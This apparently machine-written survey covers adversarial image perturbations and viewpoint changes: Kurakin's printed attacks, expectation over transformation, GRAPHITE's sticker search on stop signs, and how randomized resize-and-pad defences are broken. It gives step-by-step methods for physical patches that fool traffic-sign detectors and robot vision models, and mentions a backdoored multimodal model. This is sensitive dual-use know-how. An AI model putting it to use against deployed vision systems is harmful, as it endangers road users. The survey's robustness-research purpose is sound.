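A new view can make a classifier misread an unaltered picture, but it can also remove an error caused by an attack. Ordinary methods compute a perturbation for one exact image, choosing a value for each pixel that suits its position, and a new view moves all the pixels. Researchers who tested such perturbations with real cameras in 2016 and 2017 disagreed about how much protection a change of view gives.

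### Printed pages photographed from the front

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed perturbed ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They then classified the photos with Inception-v3, the network they had used to compute the perturbations. They compared three methods, each of which changes pixel values by at most ε on a 0–255 scale. The fast method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method takes many steps of size 1 and recomputes the gradient after each. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

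They measure the destruction rate, which is the percentage of perturbed images that the network labels correctly once the images are printed and photographed. The rate covers only images that the network labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed but not yet printed. Each figure below comes from an experiment with 102 randomly chosen images.

| Method | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
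|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12.5 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 61.1 |
| Basic iterative | 40.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 71.7 |
| Least likely class | 72.2 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |

At ε = 16, seven out of eight fast perturbations survived being printed and photographed, although they weren't designed to. Iterative methods do more damage on the original file, but their perturbations survived less often. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images whose perturbed versions the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate at ε = 16 fell to 5.1% for the fast method but rose to 60.0% for the basic iterative one. They suspect that iterative methods reach such high confidence through subtle patterns that a photograph doesn't preserve.

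The test involved very little change of viewpoint. The camera pointed roughly straight at the page, and software used codes printed in the corners to warp each picture back into a square of the original size. This correction is a homography and removes most of any tilt, leaving the effects of printing, lighting and resampling. In separate tests on image files, changes of brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of the fast and basic iterative perturbations, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones.

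*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and 113 photos from an iPhone 13 Pro. This time printing destroyed the ordinary perturbations, including those of the fast method, and the network labelled the photos correctly. Perturbations computed with the printer and camera in the loop often reduced accuracy to zero. Six images are too few to explain why the results for the fast method differ between the two experiments.

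### The stop sign and the cat

Lu and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, varied the viewing distance. They photographed stop signs from a car window and computed perturbations for 100 of the pictures against YOLO, a detector (a network that finds and labels the objects in a scene). They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m to imitate a full-sized sign a few metres away. The table gives the percentage of prints in which YOLO found a stop sign. L-BFGS is an optimiser that searches for a small perturbation.

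| Sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65 | 28 |
| Fast method | 57 | 29 |
| Iterative method | 29 | 27 |
| L-BFGS | 34 | 33 |

At 1.5 m YOLO detected perturbed signs about as often as clean ones, and Lu and colleagues concluded that distance had ruined the perturbations. But the detection rate for the iterative method hardly changed, while the rate for clean signs fell to 28%. With so few clean signs detected, a perturbation had little room to lower the rate further. Better evidence for their conclusion is the destruction rate, which rose from 32% to 86% for the iterative method, though the second figure must be based on few signs.

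Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO misclassified a perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in all the others. In the laboratory, a perturbed sign was classified as a "toilet" from about 20 cm away, but only at one angle. They argued that a car could identify the sign correctly by taking a majority vote over successive frames. They called the angle test simple and admitted that much of their attack was directed at irrelevant outputs of the detector.

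A week later Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary perturbations fail when the view changes, but disputed the conclusion. His example was a perturbed photograph of a cat that Inception-v3 classified as a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" overtake the false label. In a 299-pixel image, a zoom of that size about the centre shifts each pixel by at most 0.3 pixels horizontally or vertically. He then produced a cat picture that kept its false label under random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Before the end of the year, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, themselves reported physical objects that fooled detectors.

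### The inner product

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had already offered an explanation for the fragility. Close to a given picture x, a network's score for a label is nearly linear in the pixel values:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + w·δ,

where w is the gradient of the score and the inner product w·δ adds up, over all pixels, the gradient at the pixel times the change there. To lower the score of the correct label, the fast method gives each change the sign opposite to that of the gradient. Every term then pulls the same way, and 268,203 tiny terms (for a 299×299 colour image) add up to a large drop.

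A warp T averages neighbouring pixels with fixed weights, so T(x + δ) = T(x) + T(δ), and the score becomes roughly w·T(x) + w·T(δ). The object's term, w·T(x), hardly changes, because the network has trained on objects in many positions and sizes. The perturbation's term weakens because its changes no longer line up with the pixels whose gradients they were chosen to oppose, so some lower the score and others raise it. If the match were lost entirely, with random signs and terms of similar size, the sum would shrink by a factor of about √268,203, or roughly 500. Random noise of the same strength seldom fools a network for the same reason.

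The argument assumes that w stays fixed while the picture moves. If a network were exactly invariant to the warp, for instance by design, its gradient would move with the picture and an attacker's perturbation would keep its full effect. Luo and colleagues therefore needed a second hypothesis, that the tolerance networks learn for moved objects doesn't extend to moved perturbations. When they tested this on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG by cropping perturbed pictures, the perturbation's share of the score changed much more than the object's.

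### Blur, misalignment and change of scale

How much a perturbation loses depends on how fine it is. Take a row of pixels with a striped perturbation of period P, so that pixel n changes by cos(2πn/P). A shift by half a pixel with bilinear interpolation replaces each value with the mean of two neighbours:

½[cos(2πn/P) + cos(2π(n+1)/P)] = cos(π/P) · cos(2π(n+½)/P).

Interpolation blurs the stripes, which keeps their period P but multiplies their strength by cos(π/P). The half-pixel shift also misaligns them with the gradient, which multiplies the inner product by cos(π/P) again, for a total factor of cos²(π/P). A shift of one whole pixel needs no interpolation and causes no blur, but the misalignment is larger, and the total factor is cos(2π/P).

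| Period P | Strength after half a pixel | Inner product after half a pixel | Inner product after one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Stripes one pixel wide (P = 2) vanish when shifted by half a pixel. When shifted by a whole pixel, they are back at full strength but push the score in the wrong direction for the attacker. Either shift has little effect on stripes eight pixels wide (P = 16).

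Scaling an image leaves its centre fixed and moves its edges most, so different parts of a pattern shift out of phase by different amounts. If the edge moves by d pixels, then, ignoring blur, the inner product of vertical stripes with period P is multiplied by sin(φ)/φ, where φ = 2πd/P. Enlarging a 299-pixel image by 1% gives d ≈ 1.5. Stripes with a period of 8 pixels keep 79% of their effect, while stripes with a period of 3 pixels lose all of it because the outer parts cancel the middle. Athalye's zoom of 1.002 is much milder. Even stripes with P = 2 would keep about 70% of their inner product, including the loss from blur, so either the cat's false label had little margin or the linear model is too simple for this case.

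Moving the camera away from a sign also permanently removes detail from the image. With the camera from the earlier example, one pixel covers 5 mm of the sign at 5 m and 20 mm at 20 m. Stripes that repeat every 40 mm therefore have a period of 8 pixels at 5 m and 2 pixels at 20 m, and 2 pixels is the finest period the camera can record. A pattern meant to work at both distances has to consist of patches several centimetres across. Lu and colleagues saw a hint of this in signs they had perturbed to fool a traffic-sign classifier, where the patterns came out coarser. They again used YOLO to test these signs. At 0.5 m, it detected 47% of the signs perturbed with the fast method and 67% of the clean signs. At 1.5 m, it detected 7% and 30%.

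Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, came close to isolating the effect of misalignment in a real network. They placed 330-pixel images in a 331-pixel frame, computed perturbations that worked in three of the four possible corners, and tested them in the fourth. Inception-v3's accuracy against an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner rose from 0.8% to 70.2%. Moving the image between corners involves no interpolation, so a one-pixel misalignment can remove most of an attack's effect without any blur. Against the fast method with ε = 10, accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 38.8%. Stretching the image from 330 to 331 pixels, which adds blur and a change of scale, raised the two figures to 97.8% and 51.0%. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of stretching, because the perturbations were computed for three positions but only one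 size.

*The Scissors Effect* (2026), an analysis of perturbations prepared on a surrogate model, measures misalignment as the cosine of the angle between the original signal and its transformed version. When averaged over many small random shifts in all directions, the cosine stays near 1 because the shifts cancel, so resizing matters more than shifting. This cancellation does not happen for a single shifted photograph.

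### Warping the input as a defence

If warping an image weakens a perturbation, a defender can warp the image deliberately before classifying it. Luo and colleagues proposed foveation, which crops a region containing most of the object and enlarges it to the network's input size. AlexNet's five most probable labels included the correct one for 78.4% of clean photographs. Perturbations cut this to 0.5%, and cropping to the object brought it back to 78.0%. GoogLeNet and VGG recovered from about 1% to 83%.

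However, these perturbations were the smallest that would change the label, so almost any loss of strength would restore the original one. For perturbations of a fixed strength that were at most barely visible, cropping recovered 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. Luo and colleagues also considered an attacker who computes the perturbation for the cropped picture. They argued that the defender can always switch to a different crop, and in their tests a slightly shifted crop restored most of the accuracy.

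Xie and colleagues defend a classifier by resizing and padding each image at random. They enlarge a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and place it at a random position in a 331-pixel black frame, which gives 12,528 possible versions. The defence needs no retraining, but with it Inception-v3 mislabelled 2.7% of the clean images that it had labelled correctly. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.9% against the Carlini and Wagner attack, and from 33.0% to 52.4% against the fast method with ε = 10. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition. An attacker who prepared for 21 fixed versions reduced accuracy to 62.9% with the Carlini and Wagner attack and 32.8% with the fast method. Xie and colleagues thought it computationally impossible to prepare for all 12,528.

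Instead of going through them one by one, an attacker can draw new random versions at every step and follow the average of their gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) did this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, using expectation over transformation (EOT). The next section explains this method, which comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% with pixel changes of at most about 8 on the 255 scale, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network erred on all ten random versions. The 21-version attack had fitted its perturbations too closely to those 21. Another group's defence, which cropped and rescaled the input, failed in the same way. The attacker needs to know only how the defender draws the transformation, so Luo and colleagues' option of switching crops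 helps only while the set of possible crops stays secret.

Later tests on newer networks gave similar results. *DRIFT* (2025) attacked two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, changing each pixel by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. Once the attack took the defence into account, accuracy dropped close to zero on all four networks, whether the defence was JPEG compression or BaRT, which applies random transformations to the input. Attackers who can only query the model can also use averaging. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), repeating each query up to ten times and averaging the answers gave almost 80% success against a defence that randomises the input of a CIFAR-10 network. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in a model that takes images and text and in which the attacker has already planted a backdoor.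 Some input transformations stopped the adversarial images until the attacker included the transformation in the optimisation.

*Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) still uses the idea, averaging a detector's output over randomly shifted crops and sizes. The idea makes most sense against attackers who work on a surrogate model and don't know about the defence, and their success rates are indeed low. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), two standard transfer attacks prepared on Inception-v3 fooled the random resize-and-pad defence in 8.0% and 12.0% of cases, and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet in 9.4% and 12.8%. If the resize-and-pad defence runs on that same network, as Xie and colleagues' competition entry did, the random warps lower the success rates by only about one percentage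 point, and adversarial training accounts for the rest of the protection.

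## Optimising one perturbation over many viewpoints

Expectation over transformation (EOT) began as a way to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, and was later used to break the randomised defences. Athalye and colleagues use EOT to compute a single perturbation that works on average over randomly sampled views, so the attacker has to specify in advance how the views will vary.

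### The objective and the constraint

Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one and y* the label the attacker wants. An ordinary targeted attack solves

maximise log P(y* | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε,

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to y*. EOT replaces both parts with averages over transformations t drawn from a chosen distribution T:

maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′))] subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε.

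E is the average over t, and d measures how different two images look. Athalye and colleagues apply d after the transformation because viewers only see the transformed version. This matters most for 3D objects, where x is a flat colour map wrapped around a shape, because a change on the side facing away from the camera does not increase d in that view.

In practice they drop the hard limit and charge a price λ for visible changes:

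maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))].

They measure d in LAB, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. A higher λ gives a fainter perturbation that works in fewer views.

### The gradient and the loop

The attacker can only change x′, but the classifier receives t(x′), so the gradient has to pass back through the warp. This is easy because the warp is affine in the pixel values once the pose is fixed. Each pixel of the new view is a weighted sum of pixels of x′ plus a constant for the background, so the view is Mx′ + b, where each row of M holds the interpolation weights for one pixel. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels of the view, the gradient with respect to x′ is Mᵀg.

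In the earlier example of bilinear interpolation, the four original pixels behind one warped pixel had weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and they receive the same shares of its gradient. Every view thus yields a gradient on the pixel grid of x′, where the attacker can average them. The loop is:

1. Start from the original picture and draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current x′ and run the classifier on the results.
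3. Compute the gradient of the objective for each view and pass it back through that view's M.
4. Average the gradients, take a step, and clip the pixel values to the valid range.
5. Draw new transformations and repeat.

The new draws in step 5 prevent the overfitting that weakened the attack on 21 fixed versions in the previous section. For solid objects, where each new pose must be rendered, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 and replaced at least eight poses at every step. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), a study of models that control robots, averages the gradients of eight draws per update, though only the position of the printed square varies between them. The random error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent draws, so using eight draws instead of 40 makes the gradient about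 2.2 times as noisy but takes a fifth of the computation.

Bilinear interpolation can skew the optimisation when a view is much smaller than the original. At a quarter of the original width and height, each new pixel covers 16 old ones but is computed from only four. The other 12 get no gradient from that view, and the simulated picture keeps fine detail that a real camera would average away. Blurring the image before shrinking it avoids both problems.

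### Why averaging favours broad patterns

Under the linear approximation from the previous section, a perturbation δ changes the score in one view by w·Tδ, where w is the network's gradient in that view and the matrix T is the warp. This equals (Tᵀw)·δ, so the average change over views is E[Tᵀw]·δ. The best δ therefore follows the average of the gradients after each has been moved back to the original grid. Where making a pixel lighter raises the score in some views and lowers it in others, this average is close to zero, and changing the pixel has little effect on the average score.

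The striped perturbation becomes less effective on average when the picture shifts at random by up to four pixels either way. If the network's gradient stays fixed while the picture moves, and ignoring blur, stripes with period P keep on average a fraction sin(8π/P)/(8π/P) of their effect. This fraction is zero for a period of 8 pixels, 64% for 16 pixels and 90% for 32. An attacker who must limit visible change therefore gains most from broad patterns.

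An experiment on patch size in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) fits this account. It used adversarial patches, which completely cover part of an image and are meant to work in any scene. Patches optimised at large sizes worked better when shrunk than patches optimised at small sizes did when enlarged. Fendley and colleagues suggest that when a patch has more pixels, each one matters less, and the resulting pattern survives a loss of resolution.

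### Flat images, a turtle and a baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception-v3 with target labels chosen at random. The percentages are shares of views, and those in the first two rows are averages over examples.

| Test | Examples | Views of each | Target label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| Simulated solid objects | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
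| 3D-printed turtle | 1 | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball | 1 | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

For the flat images, they sampled rotations of up to 22.5° either way, scaling by 0.9 to 1.4, shifts within the frame, small changes of brightness, and noise. The network labelled the unaltered images correctly in only 70.0% of such views, but gave them the target label in just 0.01%, so the warps alone caused almost none of the successes. None of these warps tilts the picture, so the 96.4% applies only to a camera that rolls, moves sideways and comes closer while facing the picture squarely.

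The experiments on simulated objects do include tilt and perspective. Athalye and colleagues optimised a separate surface texture for each of 20 target labels on each of ten 3D models, including a sofa, a taxi and a clownfish, and allowed any rotation of the object. Most of the 200 textures worked in nearly every pose, but a minority did much worse, and the standard deviation of the success rate across textures was 21.7 percentage points.

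For the two printed objects they also sampled camera noise, stronger changes of lighting and errors in each colour channel, because their 3D printer's colours varied from print to print. The perturbations were meant to make the network classify the turtle as a rifle and the baseball as an espresso. Without them, the network recognised both prints in every photograph. Many of the remaining errors were close to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most frequent label was "revolver", then "holster". The texture seems to have contained features of a whole family of objects, which would help explain why it fooled the network from so many viewpoints.

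The turtle showed that an object can fool a classifier from many directions, but it is weaker evidence about distance. The sampled camera distances ran only from 2.5 to 3.0 in the renderer's units, so the apparent size changed by a fifth, whereas a sign's apparent size grows fourfold as a car approaches from 20 m to 5 m. Athalye and colleagues also took the photographs while walking around the objects, so the success rates are not for a measured set of angles.

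### Average success and the worst view

An attack with a success rate of 82% could fail at scattered viewpoints in all directions or at every viewpoint on one side. The EOT objective is the same in both cases if the average log-probability of the target class is equal. An attacker who needs the error in every view would instead choose x′ to maximise the lowest value of log P(y* | t(x′)) over all t in the range.

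Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, optimised something close to this for K kinds of transformation. If Fᵢ(δ) is the attacker's loss under the i-th kind, which is high when the attack fails, they solve

minimise over δ, maximise over w: Σ wᵢFᵢ(δ) − (γ/2)‖w − 1/K‖².

The weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. After each step on δ, the algorithm shifts weight towards the transformations for which the attack still fails. The second term keeps the weights from becoming too unequal, since putting all the weight on one transformation makes the optimisation unstable. With a very large γ the weights stay equal, so the method reduces to EOT.

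They compared equal and adjustable weights on four CIFAR-10 networks, using six versions of each image: the original, two mirror images, a crop, and changes of brightness and gamma (a curve that lightens or darkens mid-tones). Any wrong label counted as a success. With equal weights, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of the versions, averaged over the four networks, but only 61.4% of the images fooled the network in all six versions. Adjustable weights raised these figures to 88.8% and 67.1%. None of the six versions is a tilted view, so the size of the gain may not carry over to camera poses.

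Wang and colleagues describe uniform averaging as the usual practice in earlier attacks. One likely reason is the computation needed to target the worst pose instead. Six versions are easy to check, but over a continuous range the attacker would have to find the worst pose again at every step, and the loss over warps has many separate peaks.

The logarithm in EOT's objective already moves it partway towards optimising the worst case, because raising the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 in a failing view adds as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1 in a better one. *AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) goes further in this direction. The goal is to make a detector report a stop sign where there is only a misleading picture. The loss is zero at every angle where the detector's confidence already exceeds the reporting threshold, so only the failing angles influence the next step.

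### From camera poses to a distribution of homographies

To use EOT on a flat sign, an attacker needs a supply of random homographies. One way is to draw camera poses and turn each into a matrix. For a camera with focal length f pixels and a sign in the centre of the image, photographed face-on from distance D₀, suppose the sign turns by an angle θ and the distance changes to D. With s = D₀/D and pixels counted from the principal point, the homography has the rows

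(s·cos θ, 0, 0), (0, s, 0), (−s·sin θ / f, 0, 1).

Setting s = 1 and θ = 45° gives the matrix from the example in the first section. Drawing θ and D at random gives a distribution over homographies, which determines the weight of each view. Drawing angles uniformly between −50° and 50° gives a steep view the same weight as a frontal one, even if a driver spends most of the approach nearly in front of the sign.

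GRAPHITE, the sticker attack by Feng and colleagues, works this way. Its matrix is a product H = APR, in which R rotates and moves the sign in space, P projects it onto the image plane and A converts the result into pixels. Feng and colleagues draw the angle about the vertical axis from the range of ±50° and also vary the distance. Three steps follow:

- They crop the picture to the smallest square that contains the sign, with a random error of about 3% of the image size, and enlarge it to the original resolution. A detector that passes signs to a classifier makes similar errors.
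- They raise every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a random power between 1/3.5 and 3.5 to imitate changes in lighting.
- They blur the sticker with a random filter up to seven pixels wide, for poor focus and imprecise printing.

The model varies two of a camera's six degrees of freedom. It leaves out views from below and camera roll, although the random crop accounts for small shifts.

Most attacks rely on simpler image filters and affine transformations, according to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023). *Vision Transformers* (2025), for instance, rotates the sampled patches by up to 20°, scales them to between 25% and 125% of their size, and shears them by up to 0.7 in place of perspective. If 0.7 is the sideways shift per unit of height, the shear squeezes the patch as much as a 60° tilt about a slanted axis, seen from far away. At road distances, shear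 is a fair substitute for perspective, but it always slants the patch as it squeezes it, whereas simply turning a sign makes it look narrower without slanting it.

The other common way to produce homographies is to jitter the four corners of the image and solve for the matrix, as in the transfer attack from *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. This requires no focal length, distance or sign size, but moving the corners independently can produce views that no camera would take. In the example at 5 m, a turn of 45° makes the near edge 158 pixels tall, the far edge 142 pixels tall and the sign 106 pixels wide. Jitter can produce the same two edges with the width still at 150 pixels. That camera could not produce this view with the sign in the middle of the image, because the heights of the edges determine the distance and the angle, which together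 determine the width.

Jitter also rarely produces the steep views that occur in practice. If each corner moves at random by up to 30% of the side in either direction, fewer than 2% of draws narrow both horizontal edges as much as a 45° turn would. If the turn angle is instead drawn uniformly from ±50°, 10% of draws are steeper than 45°. An attacker who jitters corners therefore optimises the perturbation partly for impossible views and trains little on oblique ones. Jitter makes more sense when the camera is unknown or the crop is unreliable.

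A third route keeps the convenience of four corners. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), a study of robots that see through two cameras, samples the position of a printed patch in space, projects its corners into each camera's image and computes one homography per camera. Both views then agree with a single physical patch. Where an object in the foreground hides part of it, the program keeps the object's pixels. Gradients from both views pass back through the interpolation to the same printed pattern. (The sticker attack RP2, which the section on traffic signs describes, also uses photographs of the real sign.)

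### GRAPHITE's search without gradients

EOT as described so far requires white-box access. GRAPHITE also works as a hard-label attack, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. Feng and colleagues apply 100 random transformations to the altered sign and measure the share that produce the target label, which they call transform-robustness. A small change to the sign can raise this share from, for example, 62% to 63%, so a search can detect improvements that a single label would not show.

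The full objective has two parts. With M now standing for a mask, the set of pixels the sticker may cover, they look for the M and δ that minimise

λ·(number of pixels in M) − E[F(t(x + M·δ)) = y*],

where the second term is the transform-robustness. Finding the best mask is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time, so they proceed in steps:

1. Cover the whole sign with a picture of the target sign. A stop sign, for example, starts out completely hidden under a speed-limit sign.
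2. Cut out one small square of the cover at a time, measure how far the transform-robustness falls, and rank the squares by their importance.
3. Find by binary search how many of the least important squares can go at once while the transform-robustness stays at 85% or more.
4. Go through the remaining squares one by one and remove each whose removal improves the objective, as long as the transform-robustness stays above 65%.
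5. With the mask fixed, improve the colours. Add a small random pattern u to δ, measure the change in transform-robustness, and use (change/β)·u as an estimate of the gradient, where β is the size of the pattern. Average ten such estimates per step.

The result is a patchwork that leaves the original sign readable to people in the examples Feng and colleagues show. They optimise the colours on a 32×32 grid and then enlarge them, which also keeps the pattern coarse enough for a camera to record.

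They ran the search on a classifier for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes and thus 1,806 pairs of true and target labels. The table shows averages over all pairs.

| Setting | Target label over sampled warps | Share of image covered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 77.8% | 16.6% | 126,000 |
| Squares in random order | 76.4% | 17.2% | 62,100 |
| Random order, one warp instead of 100 | 19.9% | 11.0% | 572 |
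| Sticker may extend beyond the sign | 86.7% | 14.4% | 149,000 |

Ranking the squares hardly helps and doubles the number of queries. Sampling many warps matters far more. Feng and colleagues ran an existing hard-label attack that ignored transformations on 90 pairs, and its results produced the target label in only 1.5% of warps after 920,000 queries. When they required the same attack to succeed in 80% of warps, it did so for 81 pairs, but with about two million queries and stickers that covered 59% of the image.

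Results varied widely between signs around the average of 77.8%. Some attacks on triangular signs failed completely, because a round or octagonal target doesn't fit inside a triangle. The task is easier with gradients, and the white-box version exceeded 80% for 84 of the 90 pairs. A square patch tried in five fixed places, also with EOT, exceeded 80% for four pairs.

Feng and colleagues printed two of the attacks on a real stop sign. The classifier labelled the sign with the first attack as a 30 km/h limit in 201 of 210 photographs (96%) taken from 14 positions, compared with 86% in simulation.

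### Wider ranges and fewer pixels

The same perturbation must work for every view in the range, so each added view constrains it further. Athalye and colleagues report that a perturbation can be smaller if it only has to tolerate rotations of up to 30° than if it has to tolerate rotation, shifts and scaling together, and that solid objects generally need larger perturbations than flat images. Their average measured difference per pixel was about 100 times larger for the simulated objects than for the flat images. The exact ratio means little because they chose λ differently in the two experiments, but the larger value for objects agrees with their account. If the range includes transformations that destroy the picture, no perturbation can work.

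Fendley and colleagues measured the trade-off at constant visibility. They optimised opaque patches against a ResNet-50 for rotations within ±θ, widened θ in steps of 36°, and tested every patch over the full circle. For each range, they made patches for 100 target labels and tested each patch on 512 images. A wider range lowered the success rate at the best angles but raised the average over all angles. Fendley and colleagues suspect that different parts of a patch interfere with each other, because the change to a pixel that helps at one angle hurts at another. Patches made for a narrow range did badly outside it. All the rotations were in the plane of the image, so the results don't measure the trade-off for tilt.

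Patch size had the largest effect in experiments by Fendley and colleagues, and success dropped sharply once the patch's side fell below about 30% of the image's side. To make large patches less conspicuous, they optimised each pixel's transparency along with its colour and penalised average opacity. At equal average opacity, a large translucent patch generally did better than a small opaque one. Success also depended on the target label. With random positions, patches succeeded on 95% of images for the 15 easiest labels and on 34% to 35% for the 15 hardest.

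Distance and tilt both reduce the number of pixels a perturbation covers in the image. If the 10 cm sticker from the first section is square, it covers 400 pixels face-on at 5 m and about 18 at 20 m with a 45° tilt. No choice of objective can restore the lost detail. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a success rate of 78% at 5 m and 56% at 10 m for an attack trained with changes of camera angle, and attributes the drop to the lower resolution of the texture.

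The effect of angle is less regular. Ji and colleagues placed generated pictures of altered stop signs in digital scenes and measured a detector's confidence at every degree from −90° to 90°, with 50 pictures for each of 15 text prompts. For most prompts, confidence rose towards the frontal view. They then used EOT to learn a new "word" that leads the image generator to produce pictures that work at more angles. Because rendering each angle takes a lot of computation, they warped the frontal view with a homography. The learned word improved attack success over many angles by 59% in digital scenes and 82% in physical ones, relative to the same prompts without it. Asking the generator in plain English for a sign "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" made the results worse.

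*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested printed patches on a cut-out of a person and also expected the effect to weaken steadily with angle. It often did, but some patches still worked at extreme angles, and at some distances the effect jumped up again. These irregularities make it risky to estimate the effect over a whole range of positions from tests at only a few.

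### Outside the sampled range

EOT gives no guarantee for conditions that its distribution leaves out, which can include changes in lighting and colour as well as viewpoint. One of GRAPHITE's attacks, meant to turn a stop sign into "turn left ahead", had an 80% success rate in simulation. On the printed sign, it worked in 55.7% of indoor photographs and in none taken outdoors. Feng and colleagues traced much of the failure to an area of the sticker that was pure blue, with RGB values of 0, 0 and 1. The simulation varied the lighting by raising colour values to a power, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so it never altered this blue. Sunlight and the printer did. When they darkened the outdoor photographs digitally, the success rate rose from 0% to 52.9%.

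Warps can also make an attack look more effective than it is. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reconstructed real scenes in 3D from photographs, attached a fixed patch to an object in the reconstruction and rendered it from new positions. For seven scenes, they compared the results with photographs of a real printed patch. Success rates in the reconstruction showed 99.3% agreement with the photographs, compared with 93.5% for a simpler test that warps the patch and pastes it into the image. In close, oblique views, the simpler test predicted high success although the real patch almost never worked. A pasted patch can still look almost frontal at angles where a real one would not. A homography computed from the camera's actual pose would at least foreshorten the patch correctly.

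Yuan and Zhang then tested existing attacks in 59 reconstructions of everyday objects and 28 of driving scenes. Many patches worked in the view they were made for but failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances. EOT with realistic camera geometry widened that range, while the terms attackers add to keep a patch smooth and printable had little effect on it.

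## Warps used for transfer between models and for viewpoint-dependent attacks

Averaging gradients over sampled warps produces a perturbation that still works when the camera moves. Even with a fixed camera, the averaging helps the perturbation transfer to other models, which is useful to an attacker who has to prepare it on a surrogate. An attacker can also use sampled warps to make a single perturbation cause a different error under each warp.

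### Why a perturbation fits its surrogate

Liang and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on ConViT, a vision transformer. An ordinary iterative attack made ResNet-50 mislabel every photograph, but made ConViT mislabel only 13.7% of them.

Under the linear approximation, a perturbation δ changes the surrogate's score by w·δ and the target's score by v·δ, where w and v are the gradients of the two networks. The attacker can only use w. Part of w reflects features that most networks rely on, and the rest is specific to the surrogate and has no effect on the target's score. If the surrogate-specific part varies more between warped copies than the shared part does, averaging the gradients over many copies cancels more of the surrogate-specific part than of the shared part.

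Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, describe the warped copies as an "implicit ensemble". Attackers have long known that a perturbation transfers better if they compute it on several networks at once. Applying a warp Tᵢ to the input of a network F in effect creates a slightly different network, F(Tᵢ(x)), so 20 warps turn one network into 20 related surrogates. These surrogates share all their parameters, which limits how much they can differ.

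### The perspective-invariant attack

Liang and colleagues' perspective-invariant attack (PIA) draws its copies from the whole hierarchy of plane transformations, from shifts to general homographies. In each of ten rounds, it does the following:

1. Choose how many corners of the image to move independently: four with probability 0.4, three with 0.3, two with 0.2 and one with 0.1.
2. Move each chosen corner at random by up to 30% of the image's side, horizontally and vertically. Place the remaining corners so that the result is a parallelogram, a rectangle or a shifted copy of the frame.
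3. Solve the eight linear equations for the homography, warp the current image with it and compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss.
4. Repeat for 20 copies and average the gradients.
5. Add the normalised average to the running total from earlier rounds, and change each pixel value by 2 in the direction of the total's sign. Keep every value within 16 of the original.

Liang and colleagues include the modes with 6, 4 and 2 free parameters because four independent corners almost never produce an affine map. The corners form a parallelogram only if the two diagonals have the same midpoint. If a₁ to a₄ are the horizontal displacements in order around the image, this requires a₁ + a₃ = a₂ + a₄, and the same must hold vertically. When each displacement takes one of N whole-pixel values, the two sums agree with probability

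(2N² + 1) / (3N³) ≈ 2 / (3N).

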